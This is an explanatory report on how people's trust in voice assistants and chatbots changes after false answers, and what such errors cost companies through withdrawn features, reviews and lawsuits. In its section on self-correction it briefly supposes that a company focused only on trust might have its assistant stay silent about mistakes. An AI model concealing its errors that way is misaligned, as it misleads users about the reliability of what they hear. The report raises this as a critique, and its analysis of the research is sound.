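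Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so someone who believed everything an assistant said should trust it a little less after catching a mistake. The loss is harmful when trust falls further than the error rate justifies, for example if one wrong film date puts someone off using the assistant's timer, even though the timer is accurate.

### How believable a false answer sounds

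People find the same words slightly more credible when they hear them from a smart speaker than when they read them as search results. Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran an online experiment with 399 people in Germany and repeated it with 398 others. Each person received six answers about health, general facts and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Three contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Half of the participants read the answers as search results, and the others heard them in the voice of the older Alexa. Everyone rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

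| Average credibility rating | Read as text | Heard from a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all answers | 5.44 | 5.66 |
| First experiment, false answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, all answers | 5.54 | 5.75 |
| Second experiment, false answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Listeners and readers both rated false answers as less credible than true ones, but the gap was more than a third smaller for listeners. Speech raised the credibility of false answers by only about 0.3 points, though. The larger problem is that readers also rated false answers above 5 out of 7, so showing answers on a screen would not be enough to make most people doubt the false ones.

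Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, examined whether the sound or the conversational style makes information seem more credible. In two experiments with a total of 1,222 people, participants received passages that supposedly came from Alexa, ChatGPT or Wikipedia. The Alexa passages were audio, the ChatGPT passages appeared on screen as if someone were typing them, and the Wikipedia passages were ordinary text. Half of the passages contained factual mistakes or contradicted themselves.

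In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from faulty ones when they heard them than when they read them as ordinary text. Their performance with the ChatGPT passages was about the same as with ordinary text in the first experiment, but about the same as with speech in the second. Removing the brand names in the second experiment made no difference to the gap between speech and ordinary text, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on what people think of Alexa or Wikipedia.

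Utz, who worked on both studies, offers two explanations. In a conversation, people assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. Speech is also harder to process than text, because a listener can't go back over a sentence to find an inconsistency. Anderl and colleagues' results give both explanations some support. Participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they used the voice or the typing chatbot, and they found the voice harder to follow than either kind of text. But they didn't report putting less mental effort into listening.

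Participants in Anderl and colleagues' experiments could only listen or read, not ask the assistant questions. The rebuilt assistants hold longer, more natural conversations than the older Alexa, so the effect could be larger with them if conversation itself makes people less critical. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an article about Gaiser's doctoral research at the institute, users of smart speakers rarely question the answers. Gaiser considers interactive checking functions a possible remedy, but they work only if people use them.

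### When users blame themselves

People can also notice that something has gone wrong without blaming the assistant. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use two text assistants built on GPT-4 for help with PowerPoint and Excel. One imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and the other, SoftAIBot, also retrieved passages from the software's documentation. The researchers judged SoftAIBot's help about 65% accurate, compared with 38% for the ChatGPT version on PowerPoint and 45% on Excel.

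None of the 16 participants fully completed a task with either assistant. For the PowerPoint tasks, 12 still considered SoftAIBot's help accurate, and 8 said the same of the ChatGPT version. Fourteen assumed that SoftAIBot was right because its answers were well formatted. Only three recognised that a language model doesn't always give factual information.

In one case, the ChatGPT version told a participant to choose a "zigzag" animation that did not exist in the software. The participant searched the menus for it and wondered why it was up to them to find it. They later said they would doubt themselves "before doubting AI". More than half of the participants had trouble matching invented instructions to the real menus, and people often blamed their difficulties on their own inexperience.

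Still, nine participants began to doubt the ChatGPT version, and on the PowerPoint tasks far more people trusted SoftAIBot than trusted the less accurate assistant. On the Excel tasks there was no clear difference in trust. The study was small, and the numbered steps that impressed its participants have no direct equivalent in speech. But speech can also be fluent, and fluent wording can have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots. The evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

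A cook who follows a bad suggestion from a smart speaker could make the same mistake as the PowerPoint user and blame their own cooking when the dish fails. In one of the few studies of an LLM in a smart speaker, *Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2025), 12 people made a salad with help from GPT-3.5, which spoke through Alexa. Participants began to treat the assistant as a personal assistant or even a partner, not just a tool for reading out recipes. That might make people more forgiving of mistakes or readier to follow bad advice, but this exploratory study wasn't designed to determine which.

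### Which failures people hold against an assistant

The most detailed study of noticed errors in voice assistants is *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, by Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023). They collected 199 failures from 107 people who used assistants such as Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, and sorted the failures into 12 kinds. They also interviewed 12 users about mistakes they had experienced.

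They then surveyed 268 users in the United States. Each read 12 short scenarios, one for each kind of failure, and imagined that an assistant they had used before had made the mistake. After each scenario, the participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in three statements: that the assistant can generally respond accurately to commands (ability), that its makers designed it to satisfy users' commands (benevolence), and that it will not cause harm (integrity).

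| What the assistant did | Confidence in its ability | Confidence in its benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Woke up when nobody had called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Woke up too late | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Couldn't hear properly over background noise | 49.2 | 57.9 |
| Stopped listening too early | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Said it didn't understand | 45.3 | 52.5 |
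| Gave wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Took the request but did nothing | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Did something other than what the user meant | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| Misheard the words | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Didn't respond when called | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Kept listening too long | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Wrong information ranked seventh of the 12 failures for confidence in the assistant's ability. Confidence in ability was lower when the assistant kept listening too long, perhaps because this visibly wastes the user's time. But wrong information produced the lowest confidence in integrity of all 12 failures, at 53.6, compared with 61.8 when the assistant didn't respond to its wake word.

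People rated a statement about harm, so the low integrity score does not necessarily mean they thought the assistant was dishonest. One of the collected failures shows why wrong information might seem harmful. An assistant told someone that a Taco Bell was open until 1 a.m., and they drove there to find it had closed at 11:30 p.m. If the assistant had failed to wake up, the person could have checked the hours on a phone before leaving.

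*Trustworthiness of voice-based assistants* analysed surveys of 1,288 people who took part in simulated exchanges in which Alexa or Google Assistant presented news. The credibility of the information and the company's reputation were more strongly associated with the assistant's perceived integrity and competence than with other aspects of trust. These are correlations, so people who already trusted an assistant may have found its news more credible.

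People were most forgiving when they could see how the mistake had happened. One user asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the martial arts fighter, and the assistant answered about the whisky company, saying Johnny Walker was founded in 1865. Of the failures in the table, this kind left users with the most confidence in the assistant. Baughan and colleagues found that users tended to blame their own wording for these failures, which they would have no reason to do if the assistant had invented a fact about the fighter.

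The survey has no scenario in which the assistant worked properly, so its results rank the failures but don't show how much each one reduces trust. A confidence score of 44 after wrong information would be a large drop from 80 but a small one from 50. The participants also only imagined the failures. All the failures came from assistants that had not yet been rebuilt on language models, and people may judge a fluent, conversational assistant differently. Each scenario made the mistake obvious, so the scores apply only to errors that people notice.

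### Dropping a task and coming back to it

After a failure, most of the people Baughan and colleagues interviewed kept using their assistant for simple things such as music. They typically stopped using it for the task that had gone wrong, then tried that task again later. One person whose assistant had chosen the wrong contact placed the next couple of calls by hand, then tried the assistant again some time later, on the way to the car with keys in one hand.

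Others kept using the assistant for the same kind of task but limited what they asked for. Someone who had failed to find a sweater by voice still used the assistant to shop for groceries. Another kept asking for music but was wary of requesting artists whose names it might not recognise. By analogy, a person who catches a false answer about film history might stop asking about films but still ask about the weather. This is reasonable if the assistant is worse at some subjects, but a language model can be wrong about a subject it has handled well before.

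Some people did not return. One who had trouble dictating text messages said they barely used the assistant for messages any more. Another became convinced, after repeated failures in French or Spanish, that the assistant could not understand them in a different language. Baughan and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Dounia Lahoual and Myriam Frejus in which failures sometimes led people to abandon their assistants. The interviews relied on memory. All 12 participants also used an assistant at least weekly, so the sample left out people who had given up for good and probably makes recovery look more common than it is.

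Trust also falls and recovers in experiments that measure it repeatedly. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people worked through a series of tasks with an AI adviser that sometimes gave misleading explanations. The longer the run of misleading explanations they had just seen, the less they trusted the adviser on the next task (a correlation of −0.28). Longer runs of correct explanations went with higher trust (0.32). Both correlations are modest, so these runs explained only a small part of the differences in trust.

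*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) shows more clearly how a single failure affects trust. People worked with a robot on two construction tasks, and the table shows how their average trust score changed.

| Moment | Trust score |
|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 |
| After it delivered material successfully | 76.5 |
| After it failed | 57.0 |
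| After it apologised and showed a sad face | 65.6 |
| At the end, after a failure and an apology in the second task | 61.0 |

The robot's first failure lowered trust by 19.5 points, while the success before it had raised trust by only 11.2. Trust recovered by 8.6 points, or 44% of the loss, after the first apology, and by 38% of the loss after the second. People ended up trusting the robot slightly less than they had before meeting it. But people can see when a robot fails to deliver material, and they may not notice when a smart speaker gives a wrong date.

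### Corrections, apologies and promises

A voice assistant can correct its own errors. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat by text with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Each person later received a correction from Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

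| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher when it corrected itself (plausible range 0.2 to 1.4). Several said the correction made Drew seem honest.

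Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But their experiment shows only that self-correction did less damage than correction by someone else, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake. It also had no group that never learned of the mistake. Such a group might have rated Drew highest, which would give a company that cared only about trust a reason to stay silent about mistakes.

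Some checks are too slow to finish before a voice assistant answers, so the assistant could answer at once and correct itself a few seconds later if a background check found a problem. However, the correction could be wrong, since 70% of the claims that the checker blocked in the earlier illustration were true. Baughan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Andrea Cuadra and others, in which self-correction greatly improved people's opinion of a voice assistant that had made a mistake, but could worsen it when no correction was needed. An assistant should therefore correct itself only when the evidence against its first answer is strong.

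Studies of robots reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) suggest that detailed, specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements. If the same holds for voice assistants, "I gave you last year's opening hours" should work better than "Sorry, I made a mistake". According to the studies reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), accepting the blame works better than denying it, and denial can be worse than saying nothing.

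*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure after a simpler repair. A promise such as "I'll get that right next time" is especially risky for a voice assistant because its maker may not be able to fix a single error in the model's weights. Sen and Lee cite research in which demonstrating a real improvement raised trust above its starting level, which no apology did after repeated failures.

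### Whether hedges and source names help

An assistant can also warn people before they find a mistake, by saying "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that hedged wording lowers trust, while confident wording raises it even when the answer is wrong. But people can't tell from general caution which answers to doubt. In the research that *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

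It matters which answers an assistant hedges. Suppose, for example, that an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them false, and that people believe 90% of its unhedged answers but only 60% of its hedged ones. Suppose also that the 20 answers the model is least sure about include 8 of the 10 false ones.

| Where the assistant hedges | True answers believed | False answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81 | 9 |
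| On every answer | 54 | 6 |
| On the 20 least certain answers | 77.4 | 6.6 |

Hedging every answer stops people from believing three false answers but also makes them doubt 27 true ones. Hedging only the least certain answers prevents nearly as many false beliefs and makes people doubt far fewer true answers. This works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the confidence expressed by models often doesn't match their internal confidence. A separately trained scorer, like the one Terven and colleagues built, might be better at choosing which answers to hedge.

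Even well-placed hedges may not lead to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which people saw an AI's confidence scores and relied more on its recommendations when the scores were high. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The same is likely with trivia, since listeners usually can't supply the right answer when a model is unsure about an obscure fact, though a hedge may stop them from repeating a wrong one. The paper also cites evidence that people's acceptance of answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence an AI states, but with trivia they rarely observe accuracy.

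Voice assistants can also name their sources, and Gaiser and Utz tested how this affects the credibility of spoken answers. They randomly attributed each answer to a reputable source such as a public broadcaster, to a weaker one such as a lifestyle magazine, or to no source. In the first experiment, listeners rated the credibility of answers attributed to reputable sources at 5.80 on average, those attributed to weaker sources at 5.40, and those with no source at 5.79. In the second, answers with no source averaged 5.91 and those attributed to reputable sources 5.81.

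Listeners found an answer with no source as credible as one from a good source. Readers rated answers with no source lower in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether text differs from speech here. An assistant gains no credibility by naming a reputable source aloud and loses some by naming a weak one. A company that judges its assistant by how credible it sounds will therefore be tempted to leave sources out, even though hearing "according to a lifestyle magazine" gives listeners a useful reason to doubt the answer.

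Source names can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they barely supported the answer. The difference is probably whether people open and read the source. A listener in the kitchen can't do that, so a reputable name may make a false answer more convincing, as when Alexa attributed a false claim to the news agency that had debunked it.

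### Whether a few errors destroy trust

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey covered text, not voice. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had personally encountered hallucinations, defined as plausible but factually incorrect output. If even a few false facts generally destroyed trust, as some people argue, most users who had caught a language model making things up would have stopped trusting it.

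| Reported effect of hallucinations on trust | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No change | 49% |
| Slightly lower | 20% |
| Much lower | 31% |

Nearly a third reported a serious loss of trust, too many to dismiss. But the survey did not link these answers to the number of errors each person had seen. Some participants hadn't known about hallucinations and apparently lost their trust when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. These participants had trusted AI too much, and they lost that trust because they learned how language models work, not because they had caught many mistakes. The 49% is also ambiguous because it includes people who had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose.

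Many participants adjusted their trust to the task. One said they trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. 38% said they always checked its answers, 51% checked some and 11% never did. Participants probably checked less than they reported. Some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically, and Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Participants were most likely to skip checking for simple facts and general knowledge, which people tend to ask smart speakers about.

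The evidence does not support the claim that a few errors destroy users' trust in general. Regular users of the older voice assistants mostly dropped a task for a while and then came back to it, and about seven in ten of the ChatGPT users reported little or no loss of trust. The claim is more plausible for people who assumed that an assistant was always right, for those whose language or accent makes it fail repeatedly, and perhaps for newcomers. Sen and Lee cite research in which early mistakes made users more sceptical of later answers. None of these studies followed owners of Alexa+, Gemini for Home or ChatGPT Voice through a series of false answers, so it is unknown how much trust those products lose with each error users notice.

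For volunteered facts, the unnoticed errors are probably the larger problem. Few people know enough about the history of kitchen tools to catch an invented story about them, and believing it causes no trouble in the kitchen that would reveal the error. If a listener hears three false facts a month, as in the earlier illustration, and recognises one in ten (a guess), they would catch one about every three months and believe about nine others in that time.

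## What false answers cost the company that ships them

A false answer that nobody notices costs the company nothing, at least until someone acts on it. When people do notice, customers may leave, business partners may complain and courts may award damages. False statements have clearly led to the loss of a product feature and a growing number of lawsuits, but there is much less evidence that false statements drive customers away.

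### Apple's false headlines

False statements led Apple to withdraw an AI feature that condensed iPhone notifications into short summaries. In late 2024, one summary that appeared to come from the BBC's app falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that a label was not enough. Journalists and others had also reported inaccurate summaries of headlines from Sky News, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Apple then switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy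 issues surface* reports that, for other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let people turn them off from the lock screen.

In September 2025, Apple restored the news summaries it had withdrawn, releasing them with iOS 26. Users choose during setup whether to turn them on, and Apple warns them that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Apple now accepts some errors and leaves users to check for them.

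The false headlines caused the suspension, but Apple published no figure for its cost. The summaries were optional and only on the newest iPhones, so they probably gave few people a reason to change phones. The pressure came mainly from publishers and press groups. The false headlines appeared next to the publishers' logos, and the publishers' own articles proved the summaries wrong.

Amazon could face the same pressure from the news outlets that Alexa+ uses as sources. A listener who hears the wrong opening year for a museum will probably never find out, but a newspaper that finds its name attached to a false claim has a reason to complain and can use its original article as evidence.

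### What reviewers held against the new assistants

Several articles about Alexa+'s faults include the same false answer, which comes from *24 hours with Alexa Plus*, a July 2025 review in The Verge. The reviewer, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, asked about deals on tickets for Dollywood, a theme park in Tennessee. Alexa+ offered a two-day ticket for $84, or $42 a day, but the park's website charged $122. She checked on her phone before paying, so she lost a little time but no money. She wrote that a false statement "hits a little harder" from a voice in the home than from a chatbot in a text window, but concluded that the assistant had made her life better on balance.

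Later accounts mix this kind of error with other faults. In *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, Tangermann repeats the ticket price alongside complaints about replies that took up to 15 seconds. He also cites a bathroom fan that Alexa+ could not control properly as an example of hallucination, though that was a failed command rather than a false fact.

Some faults involve both a false statement and a failed task. When Pattison Tuohy asked Alexa+ for a coffee, it replied that it couldn't make coffee, although it was connected to her coffee machine and started it once she reworded the request. The practical problem was that her first request produced no coffee.

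Other reviewers' complaints can be separated in the same way. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* is by a reviewer who had been moving his smart home away from the old Alexa because it had become unreliable. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) is by Martin Thalberg, who has used Alexa for years in Germany. 9to5Mac summarises a review by Kevin Roose of The New York Times.

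| Review | False facts | Slowness and failed commands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattison Tuohy, on Alexa+ | Ticket price $38 too low | Did not start the coffee machine at first, lost track of a recipe | Impressed, with reservations |
| Consumer Reports, on Alexa+ | Wrong day for a snowstorm | Wrong addresses for an Uber ride | Kept it and talks to his speakers more |
| 9to5Mac, on Roose's review of Alexa+ | Incorrect information, invented shopping recommendations | Ignored requests to cancel an alarm | Did not recommend it |
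| mobiFlip, on Alexa+ | None mentioned | Slow to switch lights, confused rooms and devices | Went back to the old Alexa |
| Gizmodo, on Gemini for Home | None mentioned | Slower than its predecessor, misunderstood requests | Unimpressed |

Of the five, only Thalberg reports switching back from Alexa+, and he did so because it failed at commands. When he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. He didn't object to a smarter Alexa for open questions, but he wanted the lights to work first. The Consumer Reports writer caught Alexa+ stating false facts a few times but kept using it.

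Five reviews are too few to show how most customers behave. But reviewers look for mistakes and check what they hear, so they probably notice more false facts than ordinary owners do. If even reviewers complain more about lights and alarms than about false facts, such errors are unlikely to be the main reason most people stop using an assistant.

Counts of failures don't show what false answers cost the company either. pogueman gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and reported that it got about half of them right, but the tasks were of every kind, so that figure isn't an error rate for facts. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) includes privacy concerns, intrusive advertisements and "performance quirks" among the reasons, but that list doesn't show how many people left because of false answers.

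### Whether users leave

Amazon's usage figures show no mass departure of users. The company reports that Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its online store, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). A yearly total doesn't show whether people kept using the assistant, because it may count someone who tried it once the same as someone who uses it every day.

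Conversation on Fire TV has nearly doubled with Alexa+, and users choose its top result 40% more often (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). The increases suggest that people find the new version more useful, although conversation can also grow because users have to repeat themselves, as Pattison Tuohy did to get her coffee. They provide little evidence of how people react to false facts, since Fire TV's video search can't return an invented film.

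These products can therefore grow despite making mistakes. They might have grown faster with fewer mistakes, but outsiders can't tell, because companies don't publish how many people stop using an assistant after a false answer. Amazon's engineers also gave no figures when they warned that a rare failure can put someone off using voice altogether.

Even with a company's private records, comparing how many false answers users heard with whether they left would be misleading. If 2% of answers are false, someone who asks 200 questions a month hears four false answers a month on average, while someone who asks ten hears one every five months. Frequent users are also less likely to leave, so people who had heard more false answers would appear more loyal.

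A fairer test would compare people who asked the same question and, by chance, got different answers, some true and some false. If 5% of people who got a true answer stopped using the assistant within three months, and 6% of those who got a false one did, the company would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Amazon could easily do this once it had checked which answers were false, but a reviewer with one speaker could not. Even this test would miss the false beliefs of people who never noticed the error and kept using the assistant.

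### When a customer relies on the answer

A company may have to compensate a customer who loses money by relying on a false statement about the company's services. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused to apply the discount afterwards.

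In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated a false answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

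The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the full and reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The false statement plainly caused the loss, but the direct cost was tiny for an airline. The cost could be much larger if the same false answer reached thousands of customers and many of them filed claims.

Nobody established that a language model wrote the answer in the Air Canada case, though the case is often cited as a warning about AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have been a stored sentence containing an employee's mistake. How the answer was produced did not affect the outcome, because the tribunal held that a chatbot's false information is no different from false information on a fixed page.

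The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A smart speaker without a screen can't show a link, so its maker would have more trouble arguing that the customer should have checked the answer.

Still, the decision doesn't make Amazon liable for every wrong answer from Alexa+. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer and was asking about its fares. A false price for an Amazon subscription would be a close parallel, but a false price for a Dollywood ticket would be less similar because the park sells the ticket. The decision also leaves open whether terms such as Amazon's $50 limit on liability would be enforceable, because Air Canada tried to rely on its contract but never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

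### When the answer is about someone else

People who never used the product can also sue if it makes false claims about them. The cases below concern written answers, but a voice assistant can make the same kind of mistake.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

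That figure is the company's own claim, not a court award. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, 2026) and sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

Google has failed to get two other plaintiffs' cases dismissed. In one, a Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that the activist Robby Starbuck could proceed with claims that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had generated false accusations of sexual assault against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge wrote that the case might eventually raise new questions about AI but that ordinary defamation law was enough to decide the motion.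 Starbuck had earlier settled a similar suit against Meta.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026), a report based on the court filings, describes his amended complaint. Keene says he complained to Google in May 2025 and the company privately apologised, but false statements about him kept appearing, with varying wording, until September 2026. If the wording did vary, Google probably had no single stored entry to correct.

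The repeated complaints also matter legally because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure. He must therefore prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. This is easier to prove when a company keeps repeating an error after being corrected.

It is unclear how far warnings protect a company. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong and the user had not believed the false claim. In the Keene case, Google has also pointed to its disclaimers, but the judge found that the two sides disagreed about whether one had appeared.

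A German court found Google responsible for false claims in an AI Overview. When people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond along with the word "scam", the overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the overview had confused the publishers with other firms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, because the overview made a complete statement of its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

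In May 2026, the Munich court ordered Google to stop making the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes it as a temporary injunction.

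None of these rulings has yet made Google pay damages for a false AI answer, but they show that the risk is concentrated in damaging claims about living people and existing businesses. An invented conviction for a living musician might lead to a lawsuit, while an invented story about Gustave Eiffel's birthday is unlikely to, because defamation law generally doesn't protect the dead. A company can largely avoid this risk in the facts its assistant volunteers by leaving such claims out. When users ask about a person, it can require stronger evidence before the assistant mentions a crime.

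### What the EU's new rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The new version explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, and gives a voice assistant that controls other devices as an example. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous 1985 rules.

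The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Neither purely financial loss nor being told something false qualifies on its own.

| What the assistant does | Resulting harm | Covered by the directive? |
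|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong year for a film | A false belief | No |
| Quotes a ticket price that is too low | Lost money | No |
| Invents a criminal conviction | Damaged reputation | No, though defamation law may apply |
| Wrongly tells someone that leftovers are safe to eat | Food poisoning | The injury is covered, but liability is uncertain |
| Switches on an oven instead of a lamp | A kitchen fire | Probably |

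The leftovers example is harder to decide because the directive's introductory text counts software as a product but not information. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021 under the old rules, when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

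A company could argue that an assistant's answer is information, like advice printed in a newspaper. An injured user could reply that a person wrote the newspaper's advice, while the assistant's answer was produced by software meant to give sound answers. The user's argument seems stronger when the model invented the answer than when it read the answer from a website, but no court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

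The user would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the illness, although courts can presume either one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the user succeeded, the $50 limit in Amazon's terms wouldn't apply, because the directive doesn't let companies exclude or limit this liability by contract. A company selling in Europe therefore has a legal reason to be strictest about answers that could injure someone. For other errors, it is more exposed under the directive when its assistant switches on the wrong appliance than when it gets a fact wrong.
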